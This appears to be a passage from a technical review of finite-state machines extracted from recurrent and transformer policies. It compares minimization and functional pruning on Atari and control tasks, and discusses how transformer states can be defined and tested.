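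To make learning easier, Li and colleagues added a temporary training task: predicting the expert's action at a randomly chosen later step from the current code and observation. With this prediction task, 36 of 40 runs passed across five versions of the two-cue task. But when the prediction task continued until the end of training, policies with a 20-step wait held 2.14 bits before the placement instead of 1.

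Part of the surplus was information about the object's starting position, which helps to predict the expert's later movements because it slightly changes them. The grasp cue accounted for at most 0.02 bits of the surplus. The memory fell to 1.17 bits when the researchers faded out the extra task before training ended, and to 1.23 bits when they kept the extra task but always started the object in the same place.

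In the strictest version, the memory received only a symbolic description of each observation, and the extra task required only the grasp and placement actions. All 32 runs passed and averaged 1.00 bits before the placement, although half had no rate penalty. A minimal memory can thus appear without a rate penalty if the inputs and training targets contain little else worth remembering.

### Noise, small networks and built-in states

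Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2021), in *Stability of internal states in recurrent neural networks trained on regular languages*, pushed networks toward discrete memories by adding a little noise to the activation function during training. The recurrent units compensated by saturating, meaning their outputs moved toward the ends of their range, where a small disturbance changes little. The hidden vectors then formed clusters that behaved like the states of a finite-state machine, and the networks returned to these clusters after random disturbances.

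Casey's theorem about robust computation would lead us to expect this. Noise favours fewer states only when the hidden space has no room for more, and a space of ten saturated units already has 1,024 corners available.

A more direct way to limit a network is to search for the smallest one that works. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this for 62 simple tasks on lists of numbers. They varied the number of hidden dimensions and the width and depth of the functions that update the hidden state and produce the output. For each size, they trained five networks from different random starts. They increased the size until one of the five made no test errors, then looked for a smaller size that also worked.

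Two of the resulting networks can be compared with minimal machines. To add two binary numbers digit by digit, a Moore machine must store the digit it is about to output and the carry. Each of the four combinations leads to different current or later outputs, so the minimal machine has four states. The network's 10,000 recorded hidden vectors formed four tight clusters, which Michaud and colleagues identify with these two bits. On a task of summing the last two inputs, the hidden vectors formed a grid indexed by two whole numbers, which is also all a Moore machine needs to store.

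These networks came close to the minimal machine even though the search limited dimensions, not states. A small network does not always implement a small machine, as the linear parity network with one hidden number showed, and its weights can be hard to read. Michaud and colleagues report that the weights of the smallest networks usually looked random, because many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. An invertible matrix, for instance, can mix the hidden dimensions together if the surrounding weights undo the mixing. After steps to remove such arbitrary choices, their method turned 32 of the 62 networks into correct programs. They left out tasks that no network learned perfectly, so these results do not show how often the search itself fails.

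Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, build the states into the network. Their agent moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and learns from recordings of an expert's observations and actions. The expert's internal states stay hidden. In one version, the controller has a matrix $A[x]$ for each symbol $x$ and updates its hidden vector by

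$$h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1}.$$

Each column of $A[x]$ is a probability distribution, so $h_t$ is a distribution over $d$ possible states, and column $j$ gives the probabilities of the next state from state $j$. Gradient descent can adjust these probabilities smoothly. If each column puts nearly all its weight on one entry, the controller is close to an ordinary machine with at most $d$ states. Keeping only the largest entry in each column gives that machine. Papazov and colleagues also develop a way to concentrate each column's weight on a single entry.

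They prove that machines read out in this way carry out binary arithmetic exactly, and that others simulate any Turing machine, a general model of a computer. One controller learned the simulation task from 75 recordings with inputs of at most five symbols, and it was still correct at 500 symbols, the longest they tested. It has 4,335 parameters, which by their formula means 15 hidden dimensions, the same as the number of states in the expert. Gradient descent can therefore find a correct controller with no more dimensions than the expert has states. The match is weak evidence of a preference for small machines, since the designers set the number of dimensions in advance. The controller can also be small because the agent writes its intermediate results on the grid, so most of its memory lies outside the network.

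In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) build a robot policy around a Mealy machine, whose output depends on the current input as well as the state. They group camera images and joint positions into symbols, then learn the machine from demonstrations with an extended form of L\*. The machine outputs a rough action, and a neural network corrects it using the machine's state and the current observation.

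The original L\* algorithm separates two histories only if some continuation gives them different outputs, so it produces a minimal machine. Pan and colleagues replace this exact test with a threshold on the similarity of hidden vectors from a recurrent network, so the number of states depends on the threshold. Training also pulls together the vectors of consecutive steps that have the same symbol, which could make a count of steps during a wait less distinct. The resulting policies beat large end-to-end robot models by up to 27% when demonstrations were scarce. This is evidence that an explicit machine can help a robot learn, but it doesn't show that the machine is minimal.

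A hard cap on the memory a policy reads can, like a quantized readout, understate how much the system stores. *Divide-and-Remember* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot policy at most 64 tokens, each representing a small piece of a past image. A learned selector chooses 64 tokens from each block of 128, merges the selected tokens from neighbouring blocks and selects again. On a benchmark of 16 memory tasks, this policy succeeded 38.6% of the time, compared with 17.9% for a policy without memory. But a token left out of the final selection at one step can be selected later, when its block has grown and the selector compares it with different tokens. The system therefore has to keep more than the 64 tokens that the policy reads.

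### What a small memory costs in reliability

Li and colleagues also tested their 16-code memory on two existing benchmarks. In the memory chain, the policy observes one to three bits and, after a delay, a signal indicating which of them to repeat. In the Passive T-maze, it observes a cue, moves down a corridor and must turn according to the cue. The number of bits the policy must hold does not grow with the delay. Sixteen codes are enough for every version, but only 87 of 192 runs passed, including 22 of the 48 on the maze. The table shows the number of passing runs on the memory chain, out of 16 in each cell.

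| Delay | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 32 runs with two or three bits passed at a delay of 100. Halfway through the delay, all 87 passing runs held exactly the required number of bits. However, a sufficient code could not hold more or fewer in these tasks, because the bits the policy must remember are the only thing it has seen by then that varies between episodes.

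The memory chain is more informative at its last step, when the question appears and only one bit still matters. At that step, passing runs held an average of 1.91 bits in the two-bit version and 2.69 in the three-bit version. Forgetting the other bits would have reduced the penalty for that step only.

Spare codes made training much more reliable. In a version of the numbered-display task that needs three bits, and therefore at least eight codes, Li and colleagues varied the number available:

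| Codes available | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing runs out of 24 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 23 |

The passing runs averaged between 2.99 and 3.14 bits, so the extra codes helped training reach a memory that barely used them.

An ordinary continuous memory was even more reliable. A gated recurrent unit with 128 hidden numbers solved the T-maze with a corridor of length 100 in seven of eight runs, while the 16-code memory solved it in none, even with the extra prediction task. Recurrent units with only four or eight hidden numbers failed at length 20, but Li and colleagues caution that these networks were also smaller in other ways, so memory size may not be the only cause. Koul and colleagues also could not train high-performing quantized Atari policies from scratch, so they inserted quantizers into policies that had already learned to play.

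Long delays are probably part of the problem, because training has to connect an early cue with an action many steps later. The prediction task helped without adding any codes, which supports this explanation. The controllers of Papazov and colleagues may have worked with few dimensions partly because their recordings were short and included a target at every step.

Van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks suggest another reason. They first formed a separate state for every training history and merged states later, which is impossible in a memory with only the minimum number of states. It is unknown whether the robot policies would have learned this way, but the experiment with spare codes is consistent with the idea. For now, it is safer to train a policy with more memory than it needs and compress it afterwards. Some of the redundancy in an extracted machine may then be left over from the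 extra memory that made the policy trainable.

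## Finite-state machines extracted from Atari and control policies

Nobody knows in advance how small a finite-state machine can be and still play Pong, so there is no correct answer to compare an extracted machine with. Koul and colleagues extracted machines from policies for Atari games, minimized them, and drew conclusions from the small ones. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) also extracted machines from Atari policies, but argued in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that minimization obscures how a policy makes its decisions, and analysed raw machines instead. Anurag Koul and Alan Fern worked on both studies, so the second is partly a revision of their own earlier work.

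### From thousands of states to a handful

Koul and colleagues trained recurrent policies on six games by reinforcement learning. Each network received one greyscale frame at a time, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels, and had a hidden state of 32 numbers. The games were deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always led to the same frames.

They then applied quantized bottleneck insertion, with 64 or 128 memory units and 100 or 400 observation units. They trained the autoencoders on recordings in which the policy played normally for a while and then took some random actions, so that the codes would cover more than the usual course of a game. The table gives the range over the four combinations of sizes.

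| Game | Network's score | Quantized, before fine-tuning | Quantized, after fine-tuning | Raw states | Minimized states | Minimized observation symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
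| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

Minimization did not change the score of any of the 24 machines. Quantization caused most of the drop in score, and only in Breakout and Space Invaders. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstruct poorly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The quantized policy never presses it, and the game times out. The Breakout diagram therefore describes a policy that gets stuck where the original network kept playing, and it doesn't show that this behavior is missing.

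The small machine for Pong has three states, one for each action, and the observation symbol alone determines the next state. Koul and colleagues conclude that the Pong policy needs no memory, like the optimal policy for their artificial Amnesia task. The machines for Bowling and Freeway have only one observation symbol, so they cannot respond to the screen. Koul and colleagues call these policies open-loop, meaning that the actions follow a fixed sequence. They interpret the policies for the other three games as using both memory and observations, but did not try to work out what the individual states mean.

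The Freeway policy presses "up" at every step. In this game, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a collision only pushes the chicken back, so degenerate policies can earn high rewards. A list of the policy's actions would have been enough to reveal it. The Bowling machine is more interesting because it goes through an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, a pattern that Koul and colleagues say is hard to notice when watching the game.

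### The objection to minimization

Danesh and colleagues dropped Freeway and added Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and three control tasks. They report that it was very difficult to work out what the states of minimal machines were for. Their main evidence is sets of game frames that a minimal machine associates with a single state. In Ms. Pac-Man, one state has outgoing arrows for frames from early in the game with plenty of rewards left, with no ghost nearby, with a ghost very close, and from near the end with few rewards left. In Boxing, the corresponding frames show the agent landing a punch, taking one, and standing apart from its opponent.

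Danesh and colleagues call such frames "semantically distinct". They judged this by looking at the frames and did not ask players or other researchers. In these two examples, the frames also label arrows leaving a state, so minimization has merged the policy's memory from when the frames arrived, not the frames themselves. The Pong example fits the objection better because its four frames lead into one state.

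Danesh and colleagues' counts of decision points are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a frame. A decision point is a state from which different observations lead to different next states. One of the raw machines for Boxing has 1,274 states and no decision points. Its minimized version has 19 states, all of them decision points. A reader would conclude from the raw machine that the policy never uses what is on the screen, but from the minimized one that it does so at every step. In 18 of the 20 minimized machines, every state is a decision point.

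Slides for the paper have the heading "Minimal May Not Be Most Interpretable".

### Simplifying a machine without merging its decisions

A raw machine with a thousand states is too large to read, so Danesh and colleagues simplify the drawing in four ways:

- **Sequence reduction** replaces a run of states, each with only one observed successor, by a single arrow labelled with the length of the run.
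- **Loop unrolling** removes loops that the policy goes round a fixed number of times. A further run of the policy shows how often it visits each state.
- **Parallel reduction** combines arrows between the same two states into one arrow, labelled with the number of observation symbols.
- **Start-up and termination reduction** collapses the periods at the beginning and end of a game in which actions have no effect. A person has to mark where these periods are.

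What remains is mostly decision points. The raw Pong machine with 384 states becomes a drawing with one.

Danesh and colleagues write that these reductions leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. This is true of the recorded games, but loop unrolling assumes that the network's transitions in the loop don't depend on its observations. Suppose a state leads back to itself on frame $f_1$ and to a new state on frame $f_2$, and that in every recording $f_1$ arrives once and then $f_2$ arrives. The original machine stays in the loop until $f_2$ arrives, whereas the unrolled machine leaves after one extra step, whatever the frame. In a deterministic game, $f_1$ never arrives twice, so we cannot tell from the recordings which machine matches the network.

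The next tool, differential attention, shows which pixels send the policy down one branch instead of another. It takes two frames, $o_1$ and $o_2$, that arrive at the same decision point and lead to different branches. Their codes must differ in at least one unit of the observation autoencoder. Let $f(o)$ be the value of such a unit just before rounding. The method gives each pixel $i$ a share $S_i$ of the difference between the two frames, such that

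$$\sum_i S_i[f](o_1, o_2) = f(o_1) - f(o_2).$$

For example, if a unit has the value 0.8 for one frame and −0.6 for the other, the pixels' shares of the difference add up to 1.4. The method then averages the size of each pixel's share over all the units that differ. It adapts integrated gradients, a technique that normally compares an image with a neutral baseline such as a blank picture.

Differential attention can show what a branch depends on, but not whether the branch matters. In Atari games, the two frames were often almost identical, and the parts of the graph beyond the two branches also looked alike. Danesh and colleagues suspected that many branches arose by accident during learning. They compared this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes to a shop according to whether the temperature is even or odd. The driver would do just as well by always taking the same route.

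Functional pruning tests for this kind of dependence:

1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch.
2. At a decision point, remove the least used branch. Whenever the machine would have taken it, send it down the most used branch instead.
3. Play the game again. If the score has fallen by more than a set tolerance, restore the branch.
4. Repeat for the other branches and decision points.

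Unlike minimization, this procedure can change what the policy does, because it preserves only the score, to within the tolerance. If it removes every decision point, Danesh and colleagues call the original policy a "pruned open-loop policy".

### Atari policies without decision points

All seven Atari policies were of this kind. The table shows the results for the larger of the two quantizers, which has 64 memory units and 100 observation units.

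| Game | Raw states | Observation symbols | Decision points | States after pruning | States after minimization instead | Score before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 630 | 552 | 5 | 546 | 4 | 60, 60 |
| Boxing | 1,097 | 1,095 | 0 | 1,097 | 14 | 100, 100 |
| Breakout | 1,659 | 1,608 | 5 | 1,598 | 11 | 404, 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 | 876 | 34 | 776 | 9 | 3,060, 3,080 |
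| Pong | 384 | 369 | 2 | 271 | 4 | 21, 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,244 | 2,261 | 18 | 1,834 | 17 | 2,580, 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 1,852 | 35 | 1,832 | 11 | 1,820, 1,820 |

No decision points remained after pruning with either quantizer. The score stayed the same in 13 of the 14 machines and rose by 20 points in the other. This suggests that many of the removed branches produced the same or nearly the same actions.

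The Ms. Pac-Man policy shows how little some of these machines generalize. Removing the start-up and termination periods left 19 of its 34 decision points. The policy took most of its branches only once, and no transition occurred more than four times in a game. At one decision point, the attention map mainly highlighted a spot in the middle of the maze that Ms. Pac-Man occupied in one frame but not the other. Pruning removed this branch without hurting performance, even though the map might have led a viewer to think that her position mattered to the policy's strategy.

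To check whether the result depended on their training method, Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis with R2D2, a more recent reinforcement learning algorithm. Its policies scored over 380,000 in Seaquest and over 50,000 in Space Invaders, far above the originals, and could also be pruned to open-loop policies without loss of performance. Danesh and colleagues claim in the appendix that R2D2 does better in every game, but their table shows a score of 18 or 19 in Bowling, where the first policy scored 60, and ties in Pong and Boxing.

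The paper is also inconsistent about which machines were open-loop before pruning. According to the text, Boxing was the only one, but the table also lists no decision points for Pong with the smaller quantizer. If the table is right, the same Pong policy has either no decision points or two, depending on how finely the quantizer divides the policy's memory and the screen.

Part of the overall finding was inevitable in deterministic games. A policy that always takes the same action in the same situation plays such a game identically every time, so a list of its actions would earn the same score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes earlier agents that achieved state-of-the-art Atari scores by memorizing a sequence of actions, without looking at the screen.

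Danesh and colleagues accept that every deterministic game has an open-loop solution. They reply that a network trained on the screen did not have to learn one, and that the branches in the raw machines show most of their networks did not. Pruning also tests more than replaying a fixed list of actions would, because taking a different branch may change how the game unfolds, and the rest of the machine must still achieve the same score.

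### Two descriptions of the same Pong player

The two studies seem to contradict each other most directly on Pong. Koul and colleagues conclude that the policy needs only the current frame and no memory, while Danesh and colleagues conclude that the policy could ignore the frames and rely on memory alone. Both policies score the maximum 21 points, and the raw machines are almost the same size, with 373 to 383 states in the first study and 383 or 384 in the second.

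In the second study, the policy wins each point with what Danesh and colleagues call a "kill shot", though the shots are not all identical. After the reductions, the larger machine has one decision point, which the policy enters once per point and leaves by one of three loops. The frames that lead to two of these loops look nearly identical. Attention falls on the ball and the tips of the paddles, and the ball is in a slightly different place because its starting position differs minutely between odd and even rounds. Pruning removed two of the three loops, and the policy still won every point.

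The two conclusions can both be true of a deterministic game in which nearly every step has its own observation symbol. Neither study gives this explanation, which is inferred from the published tables. Koul and colleagues recorded 371 to 374 observation symbols for their 373 to 383 states, and Danesh and colleagues recorded 369 for theirs. The tables don't show which symbols occurred in which states, but with so many symbols, most must have occurred in only one or two places.

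A game of six steps shows what follows. Each step has its own frame, and the policy always responds like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ | $f_4$ | $f_5$ | $f_6$ |
| Action | up | up | down | stay | down | up |

The raw machine is a chain of six states, one for each step. Each state has at most one recorded transition, since at most one frame follows it, and all the other entries are blank. As in the lamp example, a minimization algorithm can fill in the blanks in any way.

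Here, states with the same action never conflict, because no frame occurs after more than one of them. The algorithm can therefore merge them all into three states, "up", "down" and "stay". Frame $f_3$ was recorded only after an "up" state, where it led to "down". If we fill in the missing transitions so that $f_3$ always leads to "down", and do the same for the other frames, the current frame alone determines the action. Koul and colleagues found this structure in Pong.

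If a single symbol replaces all six frames, the machine cannot tell them apart, but it can still play perfectly by counting steps. It now needs five states, since only the last step can share a state with an earlier one. This machine is open-loop, like the pruned Pong machine.

Both machines reproduce the recorded game exactly. In such a game, each step number matches exactly one frame, and vice versa, so any rule based on one can be rewritten as a rule based on the other. *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that an agent can use the same two shortcuts to score well in a deterministic Atari game, by memorizing either the action for each state or a fixed sequence of actions.

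Bowling supports this explanation. The policies in both studies scored 60, but the machines look completely different:

| Study | Observation symbols | Raw states | Minimized states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koul and colleagues | 1 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Danesh and colleagues | 525–552 | 608–630 | 4–5 |

The study with the smaller raw machines produced the larger minimized ones. When there is only one observation symbol, the states have to encode the position in the sequence, so few can merge. With hundreds of symbols, the symbols themselves indicate the position, and the states need to encode little else. The number of states in a minimized machine therefore depends on how much information the observation quantizer preserves, even when the behaviour is equally good.

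It is unclear why the first study's quantizer gave every Bowling frame the same code and the second study's did not. The studies used different quantizer sizes and may have used different trained networks. The first study's result is good evidence that Bowling can be played without information from the screen, because the quantized policy scored 60 while receiving the same observation code at every step.

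Boxing fits the same pattern. Koul and colleagues interpreted their minimized machine as using both memory and observations, whereas Danesh and colleagues found no decision points in the raw machine. Each state in a long chain has only one outgoing arrow, but a merged state has the arrows of all its members. Because these arrows have different labels and lead to different states, merging creates decision points that the original chain did not have.

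Pong in general requires memory if the policy sees only one frame at a time, contrary to the claim that it needs none. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes the ball's velocity among the variables that matter for playing Pong, and a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. A policy without memory could not respond differently to a ball that reached the same point from two different directions, though this situation may never have occurred in the recorded games.

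Neither conclusion describes how the network itself chose its actions. Its memory took on more than 370 different codes, so the hidden state carried some information from step to step. The network also responded to the ball's starting position, so it used input from the screen. Delaying the start of the game by a few steps, for example, would help show what the network relied on. A fixed sequence of actions would be out of time with the ball, while a policy that recognized frames might recover. Neither study reports this test for Pong.

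### Tasks that vary from one episode to the next

In three standard control tasks, the policy needs to use its observations because no single sequence of actions works every time. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part arm until the tip reaches a certain height. In Lunar Lander, it fires engines to land a craft safely. The table shows Danesh and colleagues' results for the two quantizer sizes, with the number of decision points in brackets. Higher scores are better, so −77 is better than −86.

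| Task | Raw states | After pruning | After minimization | Scores (raw, pruned, minimized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, smaller | 7 (6) | 4 (2) | 3 (2) | 500, 500, 500 |
| CartPole, larger | 8 (7) | 4 (2) | 3 (3) | 500, 500, 500 |
| Acrobot, smaller | 12 (9) | 4 (2) | 3 (3) | −77.1, −80.7, −80 |
| Acrobot, larger | 42 (79) | 4 (2) | 3 (3) | −77.1, −79.9, −86 |
| Lunar Lander, smaller | 1,426 (195) | 1,387 (184) | 41 (41) | 180.4, 172.2, 165 |
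| Lunar Lander, larger | 1,389 (249) | 1,321 (230) | 19 (19) | 204.9, 197.3, 147 |

A machine with 42 states cannot have 79 decision points, so the entry for the larger Acrobot machine must be wrong. The two numbers may have been swapped.

The pruned CartPole machine is easy to explain. It mostly alternates between a state that pushes left and a state that pushes right. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a positive threshold, and uses both velocity and angle to decide when to switch back.

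The pruned Acrobot machine also has two main states, which apply torque in opposite directions. The policy pushes one way until the lower part of the arm can't rise any further, then pushes the other way to add to the pull of gravity. Repeating this builds enough momentum to reach the target height.

Danesh and colleagues could not get a clear description like this from the minimal Acrobot machine, in which every state connects to every other. But the comparison mixes two differences, the number of states and the number of observation symbols. The number of states is not the problem, since the minimal machine has only three, fewer than the pruned one. It has 11 observation symbols to the pruned machine's three, because pruning, unlike minimization, could discard behaviour that made little difference to the score.

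A fairer test would apply functional pruning to the minimal machine as well. Danesh and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this, because the decision points have been merged with other states. This is a serious obstacle in Atari, where a few merged states cover hundreds of steps and changing one branch would affect many of those steps, but it may be less serious for a machine with three states.

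Minimization also lowered some scores here, which it never did in Atari. In Lunar Lander, the larger machine's score fell from 204.9 to 147. Exact minimization preserves behaviour, so the likely reason is that the transition table had missing entries. When the game varies, a new episode can contain an observation that the recordings never paired with the current state. The minimized machine then follows a transition that the algorithm filled in to reduce the number of states. Part of the difference could be chance, since Danesh and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between runs.

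Functional pruning barely reduced the Lunar Lander machines, leaving at least 184 decision points. Differential attention still helped explain individual decisions. At the first decision point, the policy chooses between three engines based mainly on horizontal and vertical velocity, and at most others it attends to the distance from the ground. But Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot describe the whole policy concisely.

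A finite machine can model Lunar Lander well enough to produce a good policy. Tappler and Muškardin (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, group the environment's states into clusters and learn a machine that predicts how the environment moves between clusters. A policy computed from their Lunar Lander machine earned at least as much reward as policies trained by deep reinforcement learning. Their machine describes the environment rather than a network, so it leaves open whether a trained policy has an equally manageable description.

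The approach also failed on Atari games with added randomness. Danesh and colleagues found that the state sequences from different episodes overlapped somewhat, but most states appeared in only one episode, so the machine was largely a collection of separate recordings. They suggest two explanations. The quantizer may split situations that the network treats alike, in which case a better method might find the common structure. Or the network may have stored many action sequences and may respond to a new frame by following the closest one. They describe these experiments as preliminary and do not test either explanation.

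Other Atari results show that good policies don't have to depend on determinism. Researchers often add randomness through sticky actions, where each step has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of using the one it just chose. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still outperforms the human baseline under this rule, with only slightly lower average scores. A fixed sequence of actions would soon stop matching the state of the game. The open-loop finding therefore applies to the policies and deterministic games that Danesh and colleagues studied, and cannot be extended to Atari agents in general.

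Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, had a similar problem with a controller for an underwater platform. In each episode, the platform faced a different pattern of forces, often stronger than its thrusters. Lu and Liu extended quantized bottleneck insertion to this task, but even after minimization the machine had too many states and transitions to give them any insight. They then kept only the states that the controller visited under many different force patterns. In about 70% of test episodes, the controller cycled among some of these states, each corresponding to a thruster command at its limit.

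Lu and Liu's controller had to respond to something different in every episode, and its minimal machine was not small. We would expect this if the Atari machines are tiny largely because the games are deterministic.

### Replications and user studies

No independent group appears to have repeated either Atari analysis, so the interpretations of individual games depend on one laboratory's policies and quantizers. Later work has used the methods or cited the objection without testing it. *Program Machine Policy* (2023) still extracts state machines as Koul and colleagues did, including the minimization step. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) repeats the point that minimization can merge semantically distinct states, and adds that the agent acts like the resulting machine but does not work that way internally. A newer survey with the same main title, by Saulières (2026),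 classifies both studies as methods that replace a policy with a graph people can read.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the dispute because they extract machines for a different purpose, which is to get a controller whose performance they can calculate exactly. They train a recurrent policy, fit a finite-state controller to its recorded choices, and evaluate the controller on a full model of the task. One of their extraction methods lets the user set the number of memory states. They calculate the performance of the extracted controller, not the network, so the result holds even if the two don't match perfectly. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether a person would consider two merged situations different.

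If the purpose is to help people understand the policy, only tests with people can settle the disagreement, and no published study appears to compare raw, pruned and minimized machines in this way. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* already noted in 2020 that researchers had evaluated a related kind of policy graph only by computation, and called for experiments with people.

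Such experiments can contradict what researchers expect. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, including Fern, tested how well 124 people understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Participants saw maps of what the agent attended to, bars showing the rewards it expected, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

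Researchers could run a similar experiment in which people see one of the three kinds of machine, then predict a policy's next action or pick out its recorded games from those of other policies. *SySLLM* (2025) used a task like the second to compare written summaries of policies with demonstrations. For Atari, the experiment should also include games with delayed starts or sticky actions, because on the original recordings people could predict every move of the Pong policy whether they believed that it relies only on the screen or that it ignores the screen.

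## Transformers and language models

The machines in the last section came from recurrent policies, which store all their information about the past in one vector. Most language models are transformers, networks that can access their whole input at every step. A transformer that predicts the next word of a text or the next move of a game still has to use information about the past, but it doesn't have to store that information in any one place.

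### What can count as a state

A transformer receives its input as tokens, which are short pieces of text or single symbols such as moves. Each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every token by combining the activation from the layer below with a weighted sum of information from earlier positions. The weights form the attention pattern. A final step, called unembedding, turns the last layer's activation at the latest position into probabilities for the next token.

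In a recurrent network, two histories that reach the same hidden vector produce the same outputs for the same later inputs. In a transformer, two histories can have identical activations at their last position and still lead to different outputs later, because the next position also attends to the earlier tokens. Defining the transformer's state as everything it can attend to would make almost every history its own state, whatever the network had learned, because that state would include a representation of every token.

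Researchers therefore use narrower definitions. A state can be the activation at one position, the attention pattern that an input produces, or a class of inputs after which the model behaves the same way.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the activation just before unembedding as the state, because the output depends on it in a simple way, as a recurrent network's output depends on its hidden vector. They acknowledge that the transformer as a whole maps an entire sequence to a state, and that no part of it takes one state and one symbol to the next state. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) likewise describes its state transitions as more of a "simulation" than a true depiction of the network. A machine extracted this way can reproduce a transformer's answers, but its transitions don't correspond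 to steps in the transformer's computation.

### Merging in the attention matrix

Van Rossem and Saxe looked for mergers in a one-layer transformer that learned subtraction modulo 96, where results wrap around, so that 3 − 5 gives 94. They set aside 60% of the 9,216 possible problems for validation. At intervals during training, they counted the distinct attention patterns and hidden activations.

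The number of attention patterns rose and then fell, much like the number of states in the parity networks. The number of hidden activations did not clearly fall, and in a second experiment, on addition, it kept rising. The addition task has only 96 possible answers, so a minimal memory would merge the 9,216 problems into 96 states once both numbers were known, but the hidden layer showed no sign of this.

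The number of states counted depends heavily on the cutoff for treating two vectors as one state. Van Rossem and Saxe set it at 1.25 times the largest distance between vectors at the start of training, which guarantees an initial count of one. With a much larger or smaller cutoff, they counted either one state or the maximum number throughout training. A fixed cutoff can also miss merging if all the activations spread out while those with the same answer get closer together relative to the rest.

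The attention result has a different weakness. Attention weights determine where information comes from, not what it is, so problems can share an attention pattern without sharing a state in the Moore machine's sense. A network could in principle give the two numbers the same weights in every problem and still subtract correctly, even though the problems have 96 different answers. The value matrix, which holds the content that attention passes on, showed a less clear merging effect.

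All the problems had the same form, so the experiment couldn't test whether merging helps a transformer handle longer inputs, as it did for the recurrent networks.

### Testing states through outputs

Treating a state as a class of inputs lets researchers test a model without looking inside it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this for tasks in which a known finite-state machine determines the legal sequences. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold, which is 1% in the main experiment.

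A simpler test checks whether the model's next token is legal. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect-4 to show that this test can reveal little. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to play in a full column. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states without tracking the state of the board.

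Their own tests use the distinguishing extensions of the Myhill-Nerode theorem. The boundary between two states is the set of continuations that are legal from the first state but not the second, and that don't separate the two until the last token. The model's boundary between any two sequences is defined similarly, using the continuations it accepts after each.

For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues choose two sequences that lead to the same state. No continuation should separate them, so the pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. For the distinction test, they choose sequences that lead to different states and calculate two scores. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first sequence and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that actually separates the states.

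In the main experiment, transformers learned to give directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence names an origin and a destination and then lists the directions, such as north or east. The map has 4,580 intersections, and a state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. The transformers learned from shortest routes, from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, or from random walks.

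| Training data | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest routes | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The legal-turn figures are rounded, and no model was perfect. The next column shows how often a probe, a linear decoder trained on the last layer's activations, identified the current intersection. All three models score very well on these two measures but differ widely on the others.

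The differences also affected the routes the models produced. Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99% of the time. This fell to 69% when Vafa and colleagues gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one. The model trained on random walks stayed at 99%, and its routes were still valid 74% of the time when the chance of a detour was 75%.

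The random-walk model separates nearly all distinct states, but half the time it accepts different continuations after two routes to the same state. Each true state has only one correct set of continuations, so when the model accepts two different sets, at least one is wrong. Merging the two cases would change the model's behaviour, so these extra distinctions are not redundant states in the sense used so far.

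A transformer that behaved like the four-state parity machine would get a perfect compression score, because the machine's duplicate states allow the same continuations. A low score therefore indicates errors, but a high score doesn't rule out internal duplicates. The test is also strict. A pair scores zero if a single continuation falls just above the threshold after one route and just below it after the other, so a score of 0.50 could reflect many small errors.

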